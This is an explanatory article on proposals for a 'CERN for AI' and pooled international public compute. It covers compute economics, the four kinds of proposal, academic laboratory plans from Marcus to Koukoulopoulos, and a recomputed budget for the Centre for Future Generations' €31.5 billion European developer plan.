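# Proposals for a CERN for AI and for International Public Compute

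## What pooled compute is and the four kinds of proposal

Since the late 2010s, researchers, think tanks, governments and a United Nations advisory body have proposed that countries jointly pay for the computing power that advanced artificial intelligence needs. Many of them call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The label covers very different plans. Some would give scientists time on a large machine, and some would set up a state-backed rival to OpenAI or Google. Others would pay for access in countries that have almost no AI chips. The most far-reaching would make one international body the only organisation allowed to train the largest models.

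### Compute, and why countries might share it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. Anyone who holds a dataset or a finished model can copy it cheaply, but a chip that is busy with one user's work is unavailable to everyone else.

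Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. Engineers rate a machine in FLOP per second and a training run in total FLOP. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, at 200,000 chips and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. Running such a machine for 100 days at 40% of its theoretical speed (an assumed figure) would total roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a tenth as many chips, the same run would take 1,000 days. A training cap, an agreed limit on the total FLOP in one run, is therefore different from a limit on the size of a machine.

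During training, a model learns its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, from very large amounts of data. Running the finished model, called inference, takes little compute per request. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for pooling on how the costs of training and inference differ. Inference costs rise with the number of users in each country, but the cost of training does not depend on how many people will use the model, so several countries can split it.

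Suppose a model costs F to develop and R to run for one country's users. A country on its own pays F + R. If n countries split the development cost equally, each pays F/n + R and saves F(1 − 1/n). Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. Ten equal partners would each pay about $660 million for such a run, but their inference costs (R) would not change.

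These projections are probably low. They leave out staff costs and cover only one training run, though a leading company may carry out several a year. Abecassis and colleagues project that hardware costs will rise from $3 billion for a computing cluster in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, but Pilz and colleagues had already valued Colossus at $7 billion in March 2025. According to the blueprint's notes, Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, and the research group Epoch AI warned that the method behind the figures has significant limitations.

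Final training runs are also only part of a developer's spending. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final runs. The cost that partners could split is therefore much larger than the cost of one final run. However, a developer with around a billion users needs about half its chips to serve them, and pooling does not reduce that share.

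All of this assumes that the partners want the same model. If they want chips for separate projects, the saving mostly disappears, because ten groups sharing one machine each get a tenth of it on average. Each project still runs faster, since work that takes a month on 10,000 shared chips would take a year on about 830 chips of a group's own.

### Where the chips are

Abecassis and colleagues report AI compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide similar computing power. For October 2025, they give 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six G7 members combined, or 78%, 17% and just under 6% of the three groups' total.

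Those counts come from Epoch AI's list of known computing clusters. Pilz and colleagues, whose study supplied the list, estimated that it captured only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but they thought the shares were broadly representative. The absolute numbers fall well short of later estimates. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's use in December 2025 at about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, more than the chart shows for the whole United States, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. If the sample covered all countries equally well, the six smaller G7 members would have had a combined 400,000 to 800,000 H100 equivalents, well below OpenAI's figure and mostly privately owned.

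On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported a newer count of national shares, based instead on customs records, which are informative because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of computing power is lower because many of them are weaker models.

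The drop from 15–17% to 10% for China is not evidence of a decline, because one figure comes from a list of large clusters and the other from the movement of chips across borders. Smuggling makes the comparison even less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

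A chip's location does not determine who owns or uses it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. Governments and universities hold a shrinking share of compute, even in countries whose overall share has not shrunk. In the sample of Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public compute is therefore scarce both inside and outside the United States, and a pool that fixes one shortage may not fix the other.

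AI compute is available to rent. Epoch AI thinks most of it probably goes to users other than the frontier laboratories, although the laboratories' share is growing. Abecassis and colleagues would let a joint programme start on rented chips, but warn that a foreign owner could cut off the programme's access.

### What CERN shares

CERN is an intergovernmental physics laboratory that European states founded in 1954, when none of them could afford the necessary research equipment alone. Its members pay for particle accelerators, above all the Large Hadron Collider, and scientists from many countries run experiments on them. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, CERN is governed by a council in which each member state has two delegates and one vote. The members share the use of the accelerators and the resulting knowledge. CERN sells no product that its members must divide among themselves,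 and it has no power to stop anyone else from building an accelerator.

AI hardware also becomes outdated faster than a particle accelerator. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months. At that rate, a pool that opened with a machine equal to the world's best would have one-sixteenth of the leader's performance three years later. But Chatham House points out that AI data centres consist of many identical units, so a new institution could expand much faster than CERN, which needed a decade and more than 10,000 scientists and engineers to design and build the collider. Members would still be committing to repeated hardware purchases.

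### Four kinds of proposal

By early 2024 the phrase "CERN for AI" had several meanings, which Sastry and colleagues sorted by technical aim. What they called a joint AI megaproject could provide computing resources for any large research project, train frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time), work on public goods such as clean energy or medical research, or concentrate on making AI systems safe and controllable. Like CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor, all four kinds of project would have a capital cost too high for a single university and for some states.

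A proposal's aim leaves most of its design open. A safety institute might lend chips to visiting academics or train its own frontier model to study, and these would be very different organisations for a government to join. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2024 paper, is unusually frank about this in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He defines a CERN for AI as one civilian project, perhaps spread over several sites, in which many states and firms pool their resources to make AI secure, safe and beneficial to the whole world. He lists what this definition leaves unspecified: the project's basic goals, the countries involved, their incentives to join, its legal status and how it makes decisions. He also leaves open whether it builds on existing companies, whether it absorbs other AI development or works alongside it, the order of the steps, and how anyone commercialises the results.

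Four questions cover the items on that list that change what a member gets. What does the money buy? Who may use it? Do members get machine time (use of the chips themselves), model access (use of a finished model), or a share of the proceeds? And what happens to training elsewhere? The proposals fall into four kinds of institution, depending on the answers.

- A **laboratory for researchers** owns or leases a large machine, and outside scientists apply for time on it to carry out projects of their own.
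- A **joint developer** trains frontier models for its members, and its own staff decide what the chips do.
- An **access fund or network** obtains compute for people who could not otherwise get it, with money or with capacity that its members contribute. It need not own a machine.
- An **exempt developer** is an international body with permission to train above a training cap that binds everyone else.

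| Kind | What the money buys | Who may use it | Form of access | Training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory for researchers | A machine and the staff to run it | Scientists with approved projects | Machine time | Continues |
| Joint developer | Experiments and training runs | Own staff use the chips; members use the models | Model access, perhaps a share of proceeds | Continues, in competition |
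| Access fund or network | Chip-hours, credits or reserved capacity | Users in places short of compute | Mostly machine time | Continues |
| Exempt developer | Experiments and training runs | Own staff use the chips; members use the models | Model access, perhaps a share of proceeds | Must stay below the cap |

A laboratory and an access fund can both allocate machine time, but they differ in who qualifies. A laboratory chooses projects on scientific grounds, so a well-equipped university may win time, whereas a fund is for applicants who lack the means to get it themselves. Sastry and colleagues discuss the second approach for the Global South, where a country may not yet have the power and water supplies that a large data centre needs. Building those takes years, so they suggest setting aside a fraction of existing capacity at subsidised prices in the meantime. The definition of a fund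 does not require a new machine because existing capacity can be used in this way.

"Model access" can mean several arrangements, some much more valuable to members than others. If members can reach a joint model only through a network interface, whoever operates the interface can limit or end the service. Sastry and colleagues also consider transferring the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which could run and adapt the model themselves. This gives members far more independence but creates many more places from which the weights could be stolen. Sastry and colleagues call secure transfer an extremely challenging problem, and would reserve open publication for cases where the risks look low enough, perhaps after better models have overtaken the one in question. A share of the proceeds requires the least from members, since a state can receive licence income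 without having engineers who understand the model.

The joint developer and the exempt developer differ only in the last column of the table. A joint developer would become an exempt one, with the same staff and buildings, on the day a treaty capped everyone else's training runs. But the two carry very different political risks. A joint developer has to compete with OpenAI, Google and others for users, and if it fails, its members lose money. If an exempt developer fails or falls under the control of one government, it has no lawful rival above the cap. Sastry and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, any project that centralises AI could let an oppressive or illegitimate government monopolise the technology. They add that there is no widespread agreement on how to govern such a body.

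Brundage's own scenario is close to this border. He wants the collaboration to get so far ahead that a small competitor could not catch up even by ignoring safety altogether, which would give the leader time to be careful. The scenario belongs with the joint developers because it relies on a lead in chips, talent and security, and his definition includes no legal cap on outsiders. Sastry and colleagues describe a gentler mechanism, also without a ban, in which rival states would raise their contributions in step. The more each state had committed to the common project, the less likely it would be that one of them was hiding another project of the same size.

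### A facility that trains models and rents out chips

If ten governments built a facility with 100,000 chips, trained their own models on it and rented out the spare capacity, the scheme would seem to fit two rows of the table. SpaceX is a commercial counterpart, since it develops AI models and, as Epoch AI reports, rents some of its data-centre capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google.

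The classification depends on who has priority when the facility's own training runs and its outside users need the same chips. If the facility can remove outside users whenever a training run needs their chips, it is a joint developer that lends out spare capacity, and no research group could plan a year's work around it. If its statutes guarantee 30,000 chips to outside scientists all year round, it contains both a laboratory and a joint developer, and each part needs its own answers to the four questions. Outside users who pay the market price do not make it a laboratory or an access fund, because they are cloud customers whose payments are income for the members to divide.

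A promise of spare compute is unreliable because a finished model needs chips to serve its users, and the more popular it is, the fewer chips remain to rent out. A government that joins for the sake of its universities would want a guaranteed share in writing before the first model is ready.

The fourth question matters if the landlord is an exempt developer. The landlord would have to hold its tenants to the cap, or they could exceed it by training on the landlord's machines. Restricting each tenant to a small number of chips would not be enough, because a small cluster can reach a large FLOP total if it runs for long enough. The landlord would have to add up the FLOP of each training run over months, including any part the tenant ran in another data centre.

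## Calls for a shared public laboratory for researchers

The first people to call for a CERN for AI wanted a place where scientists could do research that neither universities nor companies were doing. In 2017 Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher at New York University, thought companies were too short-sighted to make major breakthroughs. The argument had changed a great deal by September 2026, when the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos called for a public laboratory because OpenAI had just made a major breakthrough.

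### Early plans, 2017 to 2024

Marcus published his proposal as a newspaper essay in July 2017, and Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted it. He believed that AI needed a new approach, combining raw information from the senses with mental models of how the world works. He argued that each of the open problems would take a single university laboratory a lifetime. Google and Facebook had the resources, but quarterly results pushed them towards narrow tasks such as placing advertisements. Marcus envied particle physicists their thousands of collaborators and billions of dollars, and he wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good. The blog New Savanna (2017) summarised his diagnosis as too narrow a range of talent in universities and too little patience in companies. He gave no budget or figure for computing power, which fits that diagnosis.

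European researchers launched CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, in June 2018. It is now called CAIRNE because of a trademark on the old acronym. Besides a network of existing laboratories, its founders wanted a central hub with computing facilities on the scale of Google's, but did not specify a number of chips. Researchers would visit the hub for limited periods, much as physicists do at CERN. In *finanziamento ricerca innovativa*, a post to an Italian mailing list, Attardi (2025) describes the institute that supporters had been requesting for seven years. It would have a stable annual budget and its own staff and machines, and researchers, rather than the European Commission, would decide how to spend the money.

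LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI, was the first to propose a facility of a specific size. Its petition of March 2023 followed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but LAION wanted the work to continue in public. It asked governments to fund an international facility with at least 100,000 state-of-the-art AI chips, overseen by democratically elected institutions. The facility would produce open-source models for researchers everywhere, and riskier experiments would be done in laboratories with graded security levels, like those that handle pathogens. The proposal is partly for a shared laboratory and partly for a joint developer, because the facility's own staff would have to train the models it released.

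Two European bodies took up the idea in 2024. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, studied the options for a large-scale European initiative on AI. The European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors focused more on scientists who use AI, such as chemists and biologists, than on people who build it. According to Research Professional News' *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (2025), the advisers recommended a "distributed institute for AI". The proposed European Distributed Institute for AI in Science would offer computing power, curated data and training to publicly funded researchers in every discipline.

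Supporters of a shared laboratory have since disagreed mainly about whether it should be distributed. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised a European AI Research Council, and the Commission then set up RAISE, a virtual institute that will grow in phases (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE's board, think RAISE dilutes their idea. They argue in *The European Commission is playing with words* that a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries should build the centre they proposed without waiting for the Commission. CESAER, an association of technical universities, summarises their argument in *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), emphasising a single centre that brings together talent, infrastructure and long-term public money.

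The case for a single site rests more on bringing researchers together than on concentrating chips. A very large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, but a hundred separate research projects can run just as well on chips spread across ten cities. Spreading out the researchers, however, would prevent the daily contact between specialists that Marcus thought universities lacked.

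### Parisi's manifesto

In August 2026 Italian local news reported that Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, had called for a European CERN for AI, without a timetable or a budget. The call goes back to a round table in Bologna on 9 October 2025. *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI* (Contucci, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), presented there, sets out twelve principles for a non-profit research centre. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

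The centre would have a small permanent staff, fellows on medium-term contracts and a rotating group of visitors, from doctoral students upwards. It would select people on merit through open calls, and everyone would be free to publish. Contucci and colleagues ask for a "steadily growing endowment" of computing power that combines machines already available in Europe with the centre's own. They do not specify a sum of money or a number of chips.

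The English text of their proposal gives priority to open-source development at the centre "when it does not endanger the public". The Italian text, Unibo Magazine's *Verso un Centro Europeo di Ricerca sull'Intelligenza Artificiale*, gives it the same priority unconditionally. The English text also adds safety and ethics to the centre's foundations, along with the aim of matching the state of the art elsewhere. The condition may have made it easier for Hinton and Bengio, who warn of catastrophic risks from AI, to sign alongside LeCun, who has long defended open release. Neither text specifies who would decide that a model is too dangerous to publish, and that person would have a good deal of power at a laboratory that promises freedom to publish.

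Parisi has campaigned for the centre since then. On 26 February 2026, he and several co-signatories presented it at the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy, as a public centre with open databases and open code. Anna Maria Bernini, Italy's research minister, gave it her full support and said it was consistent with the existing Leonardo supercomputer and EU AI Factories. Irgens and Hoos would recognise a difficulty here, since a minister who thinks the new centre fits in with existing machines may conclude that those machines are enough. In September, Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) still described the matter as a debate among scientists, which a conference in Gubbio was about to take up.

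### Koukoulopoulos and the Navier–Stokes solution

*A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026), a guest post published on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog on 17 September 2026, proposed publicly funded frontier AI systems for academic research. The post responded to an argument among mathematicians that began when OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns solutions to the equations that describe how fluids move. The argument was about how the company had obtained and released the result.

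Every researcher would have free baseline access through a chat interface and autonomous agents. Projects that need many agents or large amounts of compute would apply for them. Koukoulopoulos does not set a size for the machine. He suggests that Canada and the EU build it together, and points to money both have already committed, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers in Canada. His rules cover confidentiality and access, but do not require the models to be open source.

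Koukoulopoulos's plan differs from the others in what it offers users. Marcus and Parisi want to give AI researchers the means to invent new kinds of AI. Koukoulopoulos, like the EU's scientific advisers, wants to serve scientists such as mathematicians and chemists who would use good existing models. He calls his plan public infrastructure for science, but much of what he describes is access to models, with computing time for the larger projects.

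### From keeping talent to keeping science independent

When CLAIRE began, its supporters worried mostly about losing researchers. A well-equipped centre would give good researchers a reason to stay. Stix (2021), in a survey of the EU's AI institutions, found mounting concern about researchers leaving and foreign buyers acquiring promising companies, such as the German robot maker KUKA. Venture capitalists invested €6.5 billion in the EU in 2016, compared with €39.4 billion in the United States.

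Parisi instead argued at the Lincei that AI research had moved from public to corporate hands and that democratic oversight of information had declined as a result. La Repubblica's *Il Nobel Parisi dialoga con Schlein* reports that he called a European centre a "democratic necessity" at a June 2026 event with Elly Schlein, the leader of Italy's Democratic Party. Koukoulopoulos wants scientists to have an alternative to a handful of companies, wherever those companies are, and hardly mentions European competitiveness.

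Advocates still cite the older reason, attracting talent. Contucci and colleagues devote one of their twelve principles to it, and The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from European scientists and entrepreneurs, lists "Flagship Institutions for European Talent" among its five priorities. Irgens and Hoos give technological sovereignty as a further reason, meaning that Europe should not depend on AI from elsewhere.

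A project can serve one of these aims without serving the others. A Google laboratory in Zurich keeps researchers in Europe but does nothing for sovereignty. Mistral, the French AI developer, reduces Europe's dependence on American models, but scientists who use its models still depend on a private company. Only a public institution meets Koukoulopoulos's objection, and it could just as well be in Montreal. CERN's partnership with Mistral, announced in October 2026 to speed up the use of AI in science, serves European sovereignty but leaves a private firm at the centre of the work.

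### The argument for open academic access

Koukoulopoulos presents his case as four objections to private control. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Researchers increasingly need the strongest AI systems to do competitive work.
2. A few companies control those systems and keep the best ones to themselves.
3. The companies cannot offer access on terms that suit science.
4. A public laboratory could provide a system strong enough to be a real alternative.
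5. The laboratory would share its system more fairly than the companies do.

The need for strong systems is easiest to show in mathematics, where all of Koukoulopoulos's examples come from. Julia Stadlmann spent two years on the gaps between prime numbers and made the first improvement in a decade to a well-known record. AI-assisted efforts overtook her result within days. The need may be less urgent in experimental fields. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* argues that the United States could keep its lead in AI models and still see no faster scientific progress, because testing hypotheses has become the bottleneck.

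The best supported of these premises is that companies control the most capable models. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an internal model that outside mathematicians could not buy access to, and which it describes as significantly more capable than the one it sells. It also used unreleased models for several other recent advances.

Koukoulopoulos worries that sensitive data may leak, and that prompts containing unpublished ideas may enter systems that later reproduce them. His argument does not require showing that this has happened, because researchers who suspect it will stop using the tools for their best ideas. A company could address part of this by offering better terms, including contracts and audits, and nearly all of it by letting universities run the model on their own machines, where the company would never see the prompts. These two objections therefore support a secure public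 machine, but they do not show that the public has to develop the model.

His complaint about speed is harder to address, whatever the approach. Companies compete to announce spectacular results, while a theorem is most useful to mathematicians once they have understood it. Public access would have given Stadlmann a stronger tool, but also given it to everyone who wanted to beat her record. Tao, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first, and that researchers may stop sharing promising directions. A public laboratory would enable more people to make that effort. It could help only by attaching conditions to its compute, such as requiring users to respect work in progress, but those conditions would not bind OpenAI.

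Free baseline access is fairer than letting companies choose their collaborators. But researchers who apply for large-scale compute have to explain unpublished ideas to a committee, and the people competent to judge them are often working on the same problems and could take the ideas. Astronomers have faced this risk for decades when applying for telescope time. The risk is greater when a reviewer with a strong model could carry out an idea in a weekend.

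### Whether a smaller machine is enough

The case for a public laboratory also assumes that it could provide a strong enough system. Gruppo 2003's *Ricerca e democrazia nell'epoca delle Big Tech* (2026), a dossier by an association of Italian scientists, describes a gap of orders of magnitude between public and private computing. Bologna is due to receive a €290 million AI supercomputer, about a twentieth of what xAI's Colossus had cost by March 2025. According to Gruppo 2003, industry and well-funded start-ups produced almost 90% of the notable models of 2024, and universities almost never have the compute to repeat frontier experiments.

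Even LAION's machine, if its 100,000 chips were Nvidia H100s, would have only about 6% of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025. A laboratory also has to divide its machine among projects. If 200 projects had equal shares, each would have 500 chips and could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of theoretical speed, which is 1/400 of what Colossus could put into a single run over the same period.

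Plenty of research fits within such a share. Contucci and colleagues want small and medium-sized teams to work on the theory of how AI systems learn, and on models that need less computing power and data. A researcher with a new training method can compare it with the old one on small models and see whether its advantage grows or shrinks as the models get larger. But the trend may not continue in frontier models, and the laboratory would have to persuade a company to test the method at that scale.

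A laboratory with unusual data is even better placed. CERN and Mistral plan to train a specialised model called Flare on billions of simulated particle collisions, according to Dazebaonews' *CERN e Mistral AI, nasce Flare* (2026). CERN's advantage is its knowledge of collisions, which a competitor could not gain by adding general computing power.

Frontier models themselves would be harder for a shared laboratory to study. Contucci and colleagues hope that basic research will do for AI what thermodynamics did for the steam engine. But when Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824, steam engines had been in use for more than a century and anyone could look at one. The equivalent for AI would be access to the weights of leading models, so that scientists could examine their inner workings. Examining a model takes far less compute than training one, but buying more chips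 does not give scientists access to the weights. They need either the consent of the companies or a model whose developer has published its weights.

Under Koukoulopoulos's plan, serving a model to scientists would be fairly cheap, but obtaining the model would not. As a rough estimate, if OpenAI uses half of its 1.74 million H100 equivalents to serve about a billion users, it needs just under one chip per thousand people. At that rate, two million researchers, roughly the number in the EU, would need fewer than 2,000 chips. If they used AI fifty times as heavily as an ordinary customer, they would need some 87,000. That would require a machine on the scale LAION proposes rather than a university cluster, but governments could afford it.

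The laboratory could license a model from a company or use one whose developer publishes its weights. Scientists could then keep their prompts on a public machine, but the gap that Koukoulopoulos complains of would remain, because a company can license last year's model and keep this year's for its own mathematicians. To close the gap, the laboratory would have to train frontier models, which would make it a joint developer. It would also need more than Canada's C$1 billion, which is roughly a tenth of the price of Colossus. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki reach this conclusion by a different route. They criticise earlier proposals for focusing narrowly on science and academia, and their own think tank's plan would spend €30–35 billion on a European frontier developer.

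Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, goes further and argues that a European CERN for AI has to be shared infrastructure, from power stations to chips, as well as a research centre. A project that aims to match OpenAI needs all of this, but a laboratory for theory, specialised models or experimental science needs less. A biologist may lose very little by using a model a year behind the best, though a mathematician trying to prove a result before an unreleased model does would notice the difference at once.

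## The Centre for Future Generations' plan for a European AI developer

The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Reddel and Pataki work, has published a costed plan for a European frontier AI developer. In *CERN for AI* (September 2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues asked the EU for €30–35 billion over three years. Pataki thought the plan might be the EU's last chance to catch up with foreign developers, according to The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024). *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, January 2025) sets out a design for the institution, including its research programmes, membership, board and legal form.

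Juijn and colleagues propose a European developer that would run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematically guaranteed limits on their behaviour. The overall aim is AI that people can trust. They do not want Europe to copy OpenAI, because they think American companies have years of confidential know-how and will continue to have better infrastructure. The developer would still train large general-purpose models, partly to earn money and partly to give its researchers experience with projects of that size. This makes it a joint developer, and the plan includes no limit on training elsewhere.

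### The €31.5 billion budget

The largest item is 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips. Each contains two B200 AI chips, so the developer would own 400,000 AI chips. Juijn and colleagues assume a price of €65,000 per superchip, and add 28% for the connections within each rack and 15% for those between racks. Buildings, cooling and power equipment would cost €14 million for each of the 470 megawatts of computing equipment. The developer would have 3,000 staff, who would cost an average of €500,000 a year each. The last column below comes from Juijn and colleagues' chart.

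| Item | Stated assumption | Recomputed, € billion | Chart, € billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 | 13.00 | 13 |
| Networking | 28% and 15% of the chip price | 5.59 | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 MW at €14 million | 6.58 | 6.5 |
| Staff | 3,000 at €500,000 for three years | 4.50 | 4.5 |
| Energy | Three years at €0.07 per kWh | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Other operations | A lump sum | 1.00 | 1 |
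| **Total** | | **31.53** | **31.5** |

The chart's figures for networking and energy do not match the stated assumptions. The two networking markups, 28% and 15%, add up to 43% of €13 billion, or €5.59 billion, but the chart shows €5 billion. If the 15% applies to a price that already includes the 28%, networking comes to €6.1 billion.

The energy estimate assumes that the equipment runs at 80% of its capacity and that cooling and other overheads multiply its consumption by 1.25. These two factors cancel out, so the site draws an average of 470 megawatts. Over three years (26,280 hours), it uses 12.35 million megawatt-hours, which cost €865 million at €70 per megawatt-hour. The chart's €1.5 billion would require a price of about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 7. The total is still right because the chart understates networking by nearly the same amount as it overstates energy.

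Dividing €31.5 billion by 200,000 superchips gives a cost of €157,500 per superchip for three years, or €78,750 per AI chip. This is nearly two and a half times the cost of the chips alone, because it also covers connecting, housing, powering and staffing them. At this rate, €400 million, the EU's ceiling for a single AI Factory (one of its smaller public computing sites), would buy about 2,500 superchips and run them for three years.

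Electricity accounts for less than 5% of the total even at 12 cents, so a site with cheap power saves little money, and a large enough grid connection matters far more. Pay has a bigger effect. Juijn and colleagues report that companies such as Google DeepMind offer top researchers millions of dollars in shares. If the average employee cost €1 million a year, the total would rise to €36 billion, above the estimated range.

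The budget has no separate items for loan interest, data licences or grants to outside researchers. Petropoulos and colleagues later made the grants a central part of the plan without raising the total. The €3.5 billion between €31.5 billion and the top of the range would have to cover all three, as well as any overruns.

Three years of funding would also not be enough. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years. Replacing the superchips and networking on that schedule would cost about €4.5 billion a year at the original prices. With staff, energy and operations, the developer would need nearly €7 billion a year to keep the same number of chips. The authors accept that the initial funding cannot sustain the developer indefinitely, and suggest following CERN, whose members commit for at least seven years.

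### One to five campuses

Juijn and colleagues want between one and five campuses, with very fast optical connections inside each campus and high-bandwidth links between them. They limit the number of sites because chips constantly exchange intermediate results during a large training run, and long distances between them slow the run down. Governments usually want part of a machine they pay for on their own territory, but under this plan most of them would not host a campus.

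The Centre for Future Generations set the maximum at five campuses because each would then have 40,000 superchips, which it believed was enough to match the training runs that the leading companies were preparing in 2024. A single campus with all 200,000 would need almost 590 megawatts, including cooling, while each of five would need just under 120. Spreading the machine over five sites makes it easier to find clean power and lets five governments each say that they host part of it.

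The researchers would work together in one city, which could be far from the chips. Juijn and colleagues point out that American developers already separate the two, with most of their staff in California and many data centres in Arizona. The city needs good transport and a community of AI researchers, while a computing site needs land and a reliable source of clean power.

### Competitive compute in 2026

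Juijn and colleagues thought 200,000 superchips would make the developer competitive with the leading private companies by 2026. At the time, OpenAI and xAI each expected to have a campus with 100,000 superchips by 2025, and Google had ordered at least 400,000 in addition to millions of chips of its own design.

The number of chips was a reasonable target. Nvidia rates a B200 in this configuration at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the whole machine would equal about a million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100 equivalents in December 2025. If half of them were used to serve customers, about 870,000 would have been left for research and development, slightly fewer than the European machine would have equalled.

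Comparing single machines gives a similar result. The European machine would be five times as fast as xAI's Colossus was in March 2025. If the leading supercomputer's performance has kept doubling every nine months, it reached that level around December 2026. Each campus of 40,000 superchips would only equal Colossus as it was in March 2025, so the claim depends on the links between campuses. Without them, the developer would have five separate machines, each almost two years out of date.

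It also depends on the EU ordering the chips in time, which it did not do. The same machine two years later would have about one-sixth of the leader's performance. By then the EU could buy newer chips for the same money, but so could its competitors, which have also greatly increased their spending.

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. The European plan includes €24.5 billion of capital spending, or about $28 billion at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro. The four companies spent that much in less than two weeks of the third quarter. Spread evenly over three years, the European spending would each year be about 7% of what Meta, the lowest spender of the four, expects to invest in 2026.

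These totals exaggerate the gap, because the four companies also build data centres for their cloud customers, and some of the spending is unrelated to AI. The growth in their spending is more informative. Going by Fitzgerald's figures, the four spent about $250 billion in 2024, when Juijn and colleagues drew up their budget. The 2026 forecast is almost three times that amount. To keep pace, the plan's capital spending would have to rise from €24.5 billion to more than €70 billion.

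Petropoulos and colleagues argued that Europe could still compete. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a project to invest $100 billion in American data centres, a week before the blueprint appeared. Petropoulos and colleagues replied that Stargate had not yet secured the money. They also argued that the Chinese company DeepSeek had succeeded with relatively few resources because progress now depended more on new training methods and less on imitating more human text. They concluded that the richest company would not necessarily win.

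Company spending has since grown so much that doubts about Stargate's finances no longer help the case for the plan. The Centre for Future Generations also weakened the DeepSeek example later in 2025, when it wrote in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that DeepSeek's efficiency gains had still required billions in infrastructure, on a scale comparable to Western laboratories. The best remaining argument is the original one, that Europe should look for methods that the companies neglect. A developer could do that with less compute than OpenAI, but it would not be the kind of competitor that the 2026 target suggests.

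### Whether the money would be well spent

Critics of large European AI projects object to the cost, though most of them are writing about other plans. An essay published by illuminem criticises a call for a European AI "moonshot" as nationalism and vanity, and objects that it contains no cost-benefit analysis. The essay also notes that CERN has a modest budget of about €1 billion a year. Juijn and colleagues' plan would cost more than ten times as much per year. Juijn and colleagues cite forecasts that AI will become a market worth trillions, but do not estimate what share a European developer would win. They claim that only a large investment pays off and illustrate this with a curve, but they describe its numbers as purely illustrative.

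Pataki and Reddel reply that €30–35 billion is significant, but that without it Europe risks missing another technology boom. Petropoulos and colleagues call it a fraction of the €34–114 billion in public money that the European Parliament estimates Europe needs every year to become competitive in digital technology. This compares three years of spending with one year of need. Each year, the developer would take 9–31% of the estimated sum, which is still a large share for one institution. It would also cost about three-quarters as much per year as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme.

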